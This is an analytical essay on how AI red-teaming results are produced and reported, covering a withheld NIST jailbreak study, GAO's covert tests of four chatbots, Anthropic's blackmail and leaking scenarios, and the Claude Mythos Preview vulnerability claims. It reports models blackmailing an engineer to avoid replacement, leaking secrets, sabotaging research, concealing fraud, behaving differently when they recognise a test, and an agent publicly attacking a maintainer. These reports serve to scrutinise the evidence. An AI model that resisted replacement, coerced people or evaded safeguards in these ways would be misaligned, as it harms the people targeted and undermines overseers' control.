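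The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises an August 2025 report on the event in the magazine *Wired*. The targets included Meta's Llama, an avatar generator from the video company Synthesia, a modelling platform called Anote, and a security system from Robust Intelligence, the firm whose researchers later attacked DeepSeek R1 for Cisco. In two days, participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. They got some systems to disclose personal data or give guidance for cyberattacks. They also found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to use.

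Readers can't tell from the count of 139 how serious the weaknesses were, how many attempts failed or how the faults were spread among the four products. The participants and organisers had finished a report that could have answered those questions, but NIST did not publish it.

Insiders told *Wired* that officials withheld the findings to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A participant who blogs on a Williams College site hinted at the same reason in *unofficial publication* (2025), dating the affair to January 2025 and inviting readers to "draw your own conclusions". Another participant, who was anonymous, suspected resistance to anything connected with diversity, equity and inclusion. The Decoder also mentions a theory that the government had turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

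None of this proves that anyone ordered the report's suppression. The sources are mostly anonymous, and participants in a test don't necessarily know why an agency shelved the results. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden, and compared the situation to the political suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. If so, the change of government may have stopped a report that already faced obstacles to publication. Officials may also have withheld the report without being ordered to, because they guessed that their next superiors would dislike it.

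The new administration did not block everything from the programme. In November 2025, NIST (2025) published a report on the pilot that covered the spoilers, meal plans and travel advice. It identified the applications only by letter and warned that their scores were not comparable. Its publication is some evidence against the idea that officials wanted to suppress all of ARIA. It also fits the simpler explanation that a report on film spoilers causes less trouble than one on faults in products from Meta and others.

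Even after *Wired*'s story, the organisers still attributed the Arlington event to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner" in their October 2025 paper, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, though they named NIST as their partner in the qualifying round.

The lack of a published report probably affected the developers least, because their representatives attended the event. The same participant wrote in *Red Teaming 2* of meeting engineers from Meta and Microsoft there, along with officials from NIST, the government's cybersecurity agency and the White House science office. People who use the four products and other red-teamers had no such access. With the report, other red-teamers might have avoided the vague categories or tried the new attacks on other systems.

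The government arguably worked against its own interests, too. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration called for this kind of red-teaming, as The Decoder noted. It also ordered a revision of NIST's risk framework to remove terms such as "misinformation". A finished report on which parts of the catalogue had failed in practice would have helped with that revision.

Readers can at least ask how a flattering number was produced when a sponsor publishes it, but in this case they had no number to question until people involved talked to a journalist ten months later.

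### Four covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, did publish its results. In spring 2026 its staff secretly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used AI platforms in the United States. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 16 October and released on 18 November, reported that all four had produced information that could help someone carry out an attack.

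After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labelled them A to D without disclosing which was which. It also withheld its prompts and the technical details of the plans.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the full report, describes the procedure. The investigators posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI. They began with prompts from published research, which failed on all four platforms, and then improvised based on each chatbot's answers. They planned to stop a test once the platform had given potentially workable information, or after 24 working hours without any.

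News coverage emphasized that every platform's safeguards had failed within 12 hours. GAO had not set that as a time limit, and it cautioned that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

GAO then checked the answers more thoroughly than most red-teamers do. Its investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electricity companies, looked for the suggested materials on sale and visited suggested locations. They did not build anything and could not verify every step. According to Brinsa, GAO called a plan viable if someone could probably carry it out using the chatbot's information, which is a much stricter standard than Cisco's.

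### What one test of each platform can support

A single success proves that someone could get past a safeguard, but it gives little information about how often that would happen. At 95% confidence, one success in one test is consistent with any success rate above 5%. Even if the four platforms were equally resistant and the two scenarios equally hard, four successes in four tests would be consistent with any rate above about 47%. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the coverage, notes that GAO described the sample as not statistically significant.

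The random assignment prevented GAO from giving the scenario most likely to go badly to a company it disliked. But with only one test per platform, random assignment can't separate the effect of the platform from that of the scenario, so the results would not support a ranking even if GAO had published the names. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic objected to comparing the models. The objection is a fair warning to readers, but GAO had already made a public ranking impossible by withholding the names.

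The tests also can't show how much the chatbots added to what an attacker could do without them. On the report's web page, GAO conceded that the information "wasn't new" but said AI had turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. That claim is plausible, but GAO had no comparison group to test it. It ran four tests with AI and none in which similar investigators used only a search engine, so it measured how long planning took with AI but not without it.

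The results are also not evidence against every safeguard these companies use. In 2025, for example, Anthropic reported testing its Constitutional Classifiers on subjects that included neither scenario.

OpenAI's own count gives a very different impression of the same exercise. Brinsa cites a letter in which OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found three, less than 1%, that fell short of its current policy. A company could therefore advertise a 99% compliance rate by counting responses, even though GAO's success rate by platform was 100%. GAO's figure is more relevant to an attacker who needs only a few of the answers, but OpenAI's helps explain why monitoring single answers might miss such a conversation.

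All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the spring. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that they also described multiple layers of protection. GAO printed the companies' letters in its report, whereas Cisco and Enkrypt AI did not print a response from DeepSeek in theirs. It is unknown whether the improvements would have stopped the same investigators, but GAO could easily find out by running the four tests again.

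### Circumvented or failed

GAO's sponsor, Democratic Senator Maggie Hassan, had asked it to describe how people could misuse commercial AI. Her request presupposed that they could, so a finding that they mostly couldn't would have been awkward. When the report came out, Hassan said the threat was "no longer theoretical" and called on Congress to act. She is likely to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the next Congress, where the report will be useful to her. But she didn't run the tests, and GAO's random assignment, outside experts and printed replies would have made it harder to produce a result to suit her.

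GAO described its results more strongly in the short version on its website than in its summary of findings. In the summary, it wrote that its prompts had "triggered" each platform's safeguards, such as refusals, deletions or account suspensions, and that it had been able to "circumvent" them with common techniques. It said the platforms had produced "feasible information that could assist" an attacker. On the website, GAO described this as "verified, feasible attacks that would cause harm", although it had not verified every step.

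Kevin Walsh, the GAO director responsible for the work, went further in a video interview quoted by FedScoop, saying that the safeguards "didn't work" and that the products were "not fully in the control" of the companies operating them. His remarks support the news reports that described a failure. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, wrote that the guardrails "failed to prevent" the plans. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, stayed closer to the written findings, writing that investigators "could bypass safeguards".

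"Failed" and "circumvented" are both accurate, but they suggest different remedies. "Failed" is right if a safeguard's job is to keep the information from a determined person, since in all four cases it didn't. "Circumvented" makes clear that the safeguards detected the danger and blocked the ready-made prompts, so a legislator would ask why the conversations could continue after that. Someone who read only that the safeguards had failed might reasonably conclude that the companies had no meaningful ones.

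The headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*, is harder to defend. It makes it sound as if the government had discovered the chatbots plotting, when its investigators had spent hours persuading them to help.

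## A developer publishes alarming behaviour: the Claude blackmail tests

GAO's report embarrassed the companies whose chatbots it tested. In May 2025, Anthropic had published an equally alarming result about its own new model, Claude Opus 4. In a simulated office, the model threatened to expose an engineer's affair unless he dropped the plan to replace it.

A company can gain from publishing an alarming test result about its own product, whether or not the result is sound. If a model can plan a blackmail attempt, customers may conclude that it is clever enough to do their work too. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) described the blackmail after reporting that Anthropic considered Opus 4 "so powerful" that it had assigned the model a higher risk level than any before it, although that risk level mostly concerned nuclear and biological weapons.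 Publishing a fault also makes a company look candid, especially if its competitors publish less. A frightening result also supports the case for regulation, and if new rules require tests that the company already runs, they cost it little and may cost a smaller competitor a lot.

### The scenario

In the system card for Opus 4, Anthropic described a test in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. Anthropic gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer responsible for this was having an affair. Anthropic also used the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task, to tell it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing Opus 4's values. It did so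 more often when the new system had different values.

Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When Opus 4 had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic called extreme actions like blackmail "rare and difficult to elicit" and did not think its concerns about the model amounted to "a major new risk". The 84% figure is consistent with "rare" because it describes one scenario built to produce the behaviour.

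Anthropic placed many of its "most concerning findings" in a different category, excessive obedience to harmful system prompts. Early versions of Opus 4 readily helped plan terrorist attacks when told to. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left a dataset out of training, restored it and judged the problem largely fixed. Fortune (2025) mentioned this obedience, but coverage centred on the blackmail.

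In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* extended the test to 16 models from several developers. Each played "Alex", an AI agent that monitored email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge and could send messages without approval. In the main version, the prompt gave Alex the goal of serving American interests, but the company was adopting a more global outlook. Kyle Johnson, a new executive, planned to wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and install a system that shared the company's new goals. Other emails showed that he was having an affair.

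The researchers added details to close off the alternatives. Colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and his likely successors agreed with him. The researchers also repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models, Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4, more likely to misbehave.

In a second scenario, Alex worked for a military contractor, and someone claiming to represent a rival firm asked for confidential blueprints. The rival supposedly shared Alex's goal, and Alex faced no threat of replacement. The table gives the share of 100 runs in which each model showed the behaviour the researchers were looking for.

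| Model | Blackmail: conflicting goal and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: conflicting goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
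| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

The middle column is the closest match to the system card's 84%. The first column adds a conflict between the model's goal and the company's. Across all 16 models, the average blackmail rate was about 62% with both the goal conflict and the threat of replacement, and 33% with the threat alone.

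### What a model can do, would do and wants to do

People drew at least three conclusions from these figures: that a model can blackmail someone without being told to, that it would often do so in real use, and that it wants to survive.

The design supports the first conclusion well. Most of the models resorted to blackmail without being instructed to, and a few clear cases would have been enough to establish this. Anthropic also ran a control version without the threat or the conflict of goals, and no model attempted blackmail in it. The blackmail therefore depended on those pressures, and reading about an affair was not enough to cause it.

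The second conclusion depends on how often a model in use meets a situation like Summit Bridge, which the study did not measure. The frequency of blackmail in use is that number multiplied by the rate at which the model responds with blackmail. At a 96% rate, there would be about one attempt per ten million office tasks if one task in ten million resembled Summit Bridge, and about a thousand times as many if one in ten thousand did. The 96% rate itself comes from a scenario the researchers had tuned to make blackmail likely. Anthropic wrote that it knew of no such case in real use and did not expect these scenarios to be common.

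The third conclusion has the weakest support. If models had a stable wish to survive, it should appear whenever they face replacement, but GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero once it had no conflicting goal to protect. Other models' behaviour depended heavily on the scenario. Qwen3 seldom blackmailed but usually leaked the blueprints, while Sonnet 3.7 did the reverse. Opus 4's behaviour is harder to explain without such a wish, since it blackmailed in 86% of runs even when it had no assigned goal. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up, but could not say how much each contributed.

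### When the model wrote that the situation was real

Opus 4 might have treated the exercise as a test. To check, the researchers added a notice that told the model it was either in an evaluation or in real use and asked it to decide which before acting. In 500 runs, it wrote that it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time, wrote that the situation was real 21.4% of the time, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it described as real and 6.5% of those it described as evaluations.

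Anthropic inferred that artificial tests might underestimate the problem. That is possible, but the researchers did not randomly assign whether the model judged the scenario to be real. Whatever led it to write "this is real" in a given run may also have led it to blackmail. A model improvising a thriller, for example, might do both. Anthropic acknowledged that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

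The percentages also imply an overall blackmail rate, which received less attention. About 59 of the "real" runs and 21 of the "evaluation" runs ended in blackmail, so the rate across all 500 was between 16% and 30%, depending on how the runs without a verdict are counted. Without the notice, Opus 4's rate was 86% or 96%, depending on the version, so a few lines asking the model to think about whether it was in a test removed most of the blackmail.

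### Caveats and headlines

Anthropic acknowledged that the tests were artificial. It specified in the opening summary that models blackmailed when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. It added in the conclusion that placing the important facts so close together might have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses the affair because its inclusion suggests that it is meant to be used.

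Some reporters passed these caveats on. The BBC's headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, leaves out the forced choice, but the article explains it and mentions the model's preference for ethical means. Fortune (2025) covered the follow-up and noted that Anthropic had set up the tests to force the models to act. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* opened by saying that a model could blackmail developers and "isn't afraid to use" that ability, which presents a percentage from a test as a personality trait.

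VentureBeat reported that the systems "deliberately chose harmful actions". This echoed Anthropic's own language, which described models that "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions" and referred to "deliberate strategic reasoning". Anthropic's caveats were about how often the behaviour would occur, but its wording encouraged readers to conclude that the models acted intentionally.

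Anthropic's first chart was also misleading. It showed five models from five companies, with blackmail rates between 79% and 96% and an average of 86%. The chart of all 16 models, with four at 15% or below, appeared much later, although the first chart's caption referred to it. A legal commentary by LawAI called blackmail "nearly ubiquitous" based on those five models. Even a sympathetic essay, *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, described "remarkably similar rates" across providers, although the rates in the main scenario ranged from zero to 96%.

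Later coverage described the experiment even less accurately. The researchers had given the models full access to the company's email, but in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, Betsy Atkins, who chairs an advisory board at Google Cloud, claimed that every model had "burrowed into systems" it was not authorised to enter.

### The charge of fear as publicity

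In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to suit a company it is supposed to restrain. Sacks held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he believed was hurting startups. He repeated the charge in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

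The blackmail study gives some support to the charge that red-teaming serves as marketing. Anthropic went looking for bad behaviour, adjusted the prompts until it became common, and compared the models to insider threats. It put five high scorers in the opening chart, concluded that developers should run more such tests and publish the results, and ended the post with an invitation to apply for research jobs. Vermes (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, called this practice "reputational alchemy" and argued that the industry sells solutions to the threats it presents. Anthropic's advertising has since made the suspicion more plausible. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, described a commercial about asking "hard questions" of AI.

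But in some ways the study is unlike an advertisement. Anthropic's own newest model tied for the worst blackmail score. The researchers had tuned the prompts against Claude models, which if anything favoured competitors, and they pointed out that a similar search might find scenarios in which other models did worse than Claude. Testing rivals did have a promotional benefit, because it let Anthropic present the blackmail as a problem across the industry rather than a fault in its own product. Before the study came out, Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, posted that "it's not just Claude", according to the BBC.

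Sacks made more specific objections about a year later. He told Fox Business that the researchers had reworked the prompt more than 200 times to get a "headline-grabbing" result, that blackmail was "the only logical result" of the set-up, and that the model was following a form of instruction.

Anthropic's account confirms the repeated revision but gives no such number. A long search makes the final rate useless as an estimate of ordinary behaviour, but it can't account for the behaviour itself, because luck alone won't turn a true rate of 5% into 96 successes in 100 runs.

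Llama 4 Maverick never attempted blackmail with the same prompt, so blackmail also wasn't the only logical result. Instruction-following is at best part of the explanation. When the researchers told Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96%, but only to 37%.

Sacks has interests of his own. Gizmodo noted that he is a venture capitalist who made much of his fortune from technology companies, and such companies may gain from lighter regulation. On balance, the evidence suggests that Anthropic chose a striking result and presented it dramatically, but explained to careful readers how it had obtained the result.

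### Lessons from the study of apes

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute made a more careful criticism in July 2025. The institute exists to investigate dangers from AI, so they had little to gain by dismissing one. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

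A chimpanzee named Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Researchers collected such anecdotes without working out how often apt combinations would occur by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded his own chimpanzee's sessions and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Funding for the field collapsed after he published his results.

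Summerfield and colleagues argued that studies of scheming often rely on striking examples, lack control conditions, don't define what would count as evidence, and describe the results in terms of the model's beliefs and desires. They pointed to a well-known story that GPT-4 had hired a worker online and lied to him about being blind, but a researcher had suggested the website and operated it for the model.

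They also objected that a menacing cover story can make an ordinary result look dangerous. Nobody worries if a model told to recommend one dessert wavers after learning that another is better. A model that wavers between finishing a task and shutting itself down may be doing nothing more sophisticated, but people cite the result as evidence that AI threatens humanity.

The complaint about anecdotes fits the blackmail study poorly, since Anthropic reported rates for 16 models and released its code. The complaint about controls is partly right. Anthropic's control removed the reasons for blackmail but didn't test whether the contrived details mattered. A more informative comparison would have kept the threat and restored Alex's other options one at a time, perhaps starting with a way to reach the board. Anthropic said in the system card that Opus 4 preferred ethical means when it had them,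 but its account of the blackmail test gave no rate for this. Businesses would have learned more about ordinary use from that rate than from the 84% figure.

Summerfield and colleagues compared the models to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly. The performance doesn't reveal what the actor wants or predict what the actor will do offstage. The comparison weakens the claim that a model wants to survive, but it offers limited comfort to a company that gives the model an email account, because a threatening email harms its recipient even if the model was only playing a part.

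They accepted that a model capable of harm is a risk even if it has no tendency to cause it, but considered this a lesser risk because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That reassurance doesn't apply to Opus 4, which often ignored a direct prohibition.

The best defence of the study is that testers have to search for possible failures to find them. If Anthropic had sampled ordinary office tasks, it would probably have found no blackmail and learned little about what its safety training had missed. The artificial scenario would be a serious flaw in a forecast, but it is acceptable in a search for faults as long as nobody later uses the result as a forecast.

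### What happened to the behaviour

In May 2026, Anthropic published an investigation of the cause, though the headlines alone would have been enough if it had wanted only publicity. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the main problem was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats, and none of it had involved the model using tools such as email. They believe Claude treated the prompt in the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from existing text about how an AI in such a story behaves. In a related test, misbehaviour was more common when the AI character was not named Claude.

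This explanation at least partly supports the actor analogy. Anthropic's social-media post about the work, which Vermes quoted, instead emphasised internet text portraying AI as evil, which it called the "original source" of the behaviour. The post added that the company's own training had not made the behaviour better or worse. The two accounts are compatible, but the paper places more of the responsibility on Anthropic.

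Attempts to fix the behaviour showed that a good score can be misleading. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptations much like those in the tests. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. A far smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a user facing a dilemma, worked about as well.

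Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios similar to the test, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the tests, though Kutasov and colleagues cautioned that this did not guarantee safety elsewhere.

Some of Sonnet 4.5's improvement may have come from recognising the test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) reported in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that the model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising an evaluation. This is better evidence than the earlier comparison of 55.1% with 6.5% because the researchers changed something inside the model instead of relying on what it wrote.

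Outsiders could check the original work because Anthropic had released the code. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran both scenarios with newer models, after registering a prediction and what to conclude if no model misbehaved. Every model clearly refused to leak the documents. In the blackmail scenario, the models refused or hedged, and a length limit cut off some of the answers. The paper concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios. Developers can train against a published test, and later models may have been trained on text about it. The scenarios are still used, and *TrustMI* (2026) included both in its tests of six open-weight models.

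Lynch and colleagues wrote new scenarios and found new failures in models from several developers. In simulations, some models secretly altered research they objected to, helped a user conceal fraud, mislabelled records or coached an employee to disclose confidential information. The report is more careful than the earlier one. The five researchers, one of whom works at the UK AI Security Institute, include confidence intervals and warn that 20 runs per model are too few for a ranking. They also warn that a low score may only mean that they had not found the right prompt for that model. The clearest case of secret sabotage came from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models they had used to develop that scenario.

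Lynch and colleagues also described a real incident. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The incident weakens the argument that models coerce people only in a laboratory, although it was not blackmail and one case can't establish a rate.

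Anthropic has continued to publish bad news about its models. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) covers a company report that Claude models sent a false tip to police and filed visa forms during tests. By then the White House required such disclosures, so a developer can now claim less credit for candour.

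## A model withheld as too dangerous: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. The company considered the model dangerously good at finding vulnerabilities (flaws in software that an attacker could use) and at writing exploits (working attacks that use those flaws). In this case, the model itself did the red-teaming, on operating systems and browsers made by others.

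OpenAI had set a precedent in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and abusive content. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

### The announcement

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and let it read the code and experiment. Many copies of the model worked in parallel, each on a different file,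 and another copy then judged whether each reported vulnerability was real and important.

The researchers also compared how well Anthropic's models could write exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues pointed out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed.

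Anthropic shared the model with selected organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay five times the price of Opus 4.6.

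### The charge of marketing

Like the blackmail result, the warning could also advertise the model's abilities, and in April hardly anyone could check it. Anthropic wrote that more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so it described only a few. It decided who could try the model and gave them free credits. Several launch partners, including Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell protection against the attacks that the announcement warned about. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. The model was already in the news because Anthropic had accidentally leaked a draft post about it two weeks earlier, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

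Bruce Schneier, a prominent security writer, became more sceptical. In April, Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 of the vulnerabilities it fixed in one Firefox release. Schneier called this "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). He later called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* and rejected the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. Schneier apparently advises AISLE, the security firm behind the best-known rebuttal of Anthropic's claims.

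Anthropic later used the Firefox result in its marketing and exaggerated it. *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, a page about Anthropic's security products, describes the 271 fixes as "more than 20 times their monthly average". But a chart in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* shows 20 to 30 security fixes a month throughout 2025, which makes 271 about 9 to 14 times the average. Only Mozilla's April total of 423 fixes could be 20 times the average, and that includes flaws found by outside researchers, other models and older methods.

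### Why Anthropic withheld the evidence

Anthropic's main defence is that publishing a flaw before the software's maintainers have fixed it helps attackers. By convention, finders wait to publish until 90 days after reporting a flaw, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner. This defence justifies more secrecy than Evolv could claim for its knife score, because maintainers can fix the flaw during the wait.

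Anthropic also gave up revenue by withholding the model, since it could have sold access to anyone. It gave up less than it might seem, because participants would later pay a premium price and the $100 million was credit for Anthropic's own product. Still, a company interested only in sales would probably have released its best model.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the secrecy made some of their claims difficult to verify. As a partial remedy, they published hashes of some unpublished reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and nobody can reconstruct the document from it. Once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that Anthropic already had the same text in April. Until then, readers can't use the hash to check whether the flaw is serious, or even real.

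Anthropic was slow to do so. In June, VulnCheck, a firm that tracks vulnerabilities, found only 27 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger omitted the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased at the launch, and Anthropic had not revealed ten findings past its own 90-day deadline. Garrity (2026), who also writes for VulnCheck, reported that Anthropic did not update the ledger from 22 May until late summer, when it added the backlog.

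### The British government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had no product to sell and had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level challenges, which require a model to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. No model had solved any challenge at that level before April 2025.

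The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

These results support a narrower claim than Anthropic's. The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to a network with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial site, where it got stuck in the ordinary office systems.

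In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model completed the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial site in three of ten. The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement on its own, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. The first completions of the industrial site are stronger evidence.

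OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, and it completed the company network in three of ten attempts, matching the first version of Mythos Preview that the institute tested. Anthropic gave Glasswing participants a stronger version than that, but some people took the matching result to mean that Anthropic's caution had been for show.

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

AISLE sells an AI system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities, so a model that could do this alone would threaten its business. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, the company's founder and chief scientist, reported that all eight small, cheap models tested had detected the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased. For the subtler OpenBSD flaw, one of the eight recovered the whole chain of reasoning and another recovered part of it. Fort argued that the value lies in the system around a model rather than the model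 itself.

Fort had given each model the function that contained the flaw, some context about where its input came from, and sometimes a hint about what to consider. Mythos Preview had started from a whole codebase, so its task was much harder. Fort clearly stated this limit of his test in his post and called his results an upper bound on what the small models would achieve alone, but many people who cited "eight out of eight" left out that caveat.

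False alarms become a serious problem when a model searches a large codebase. FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 35,000 files. A model that wrongly reported a flaw in 1% of them would produce 350 false alarms. One person spending an hour on each would need almost nine working weeks to dismiss them all.

After a reader raised this problem, Fort gave the models the same function with the flaw repaired. He ran each version three times:

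| Model | Flawed code: runs that reported a flaw | Repaired code: runs that reported a flaw anyway |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Three of the six models gave the same verdict whether or not the flaw was there, so their verdicts are no evidence that they detected it. One was GPT-OSS-20b, the tiny model that Fort had singled out in his summary for finding the flaw at $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Fort added the new results to his post and took them as further evidence that a model needs a system around it to catch its errors. That reading is reasonable, but the results also weaken the claim in his headline.

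Semgrep, which sells tools for scanning code, ran a harder version of the test, described in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file that contained each flaw, with eight attempts per file. A model named the right function as the main problem in only three of the 80 runs, and none of those three gave a complete explanation. When Semgrep showed the models only the relevant function, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro all identified the nature of the FreeBSD flaw. They did less well on the OpenBSD flaw, which Gemini missed every time.

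Semgrep concluded that models could find these flaws reliably only if someone first described how the flaws worked, and that AISLE had provided such descriptions. The criticism is too harsh for the FreeBSD flaw, on which Semgrep's own single-function results were close to AISLE's. Semgrep also ran each model far fewer times than Anthropic had run Mythos Preview. A model with a 0.5% chance of finding a flaw per run would find it about 4% of the time in eight runs, but more than 99% of the time in a thousand. Semgrep didn't test Mythos Preview, so nobody knows how it would have done in eight runs.

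AISLE then tested whole files. In *System Over Model*, Fort described a simple scanner that has a cheap model examine each file separately and then recheck its own findings several times. Six cheap or mid-priced models found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and wrongly reported it in repaired code in only one of 18. This is much better evidence for Fort's argument, but it covers only one flaw, in a file he already knew to be faulty, and he didn't count false alarms about other parts of the file.

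The scanner's run on the complete FreeBSD kernel was a fairer test, because nobody told the model where to look. It produced a list of hundreds of suspected flaws. Fort's team reviewed the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and reported several to FreeBSD. A maintainer confirmed one, and the security team was investigating another that was about 26 years old. All of AISLE's experiments that weekend cost less than $100. Fort conceded that the scanner would probably miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE had found by other means, and he did not report rediscovering the OpenBSD flaw.

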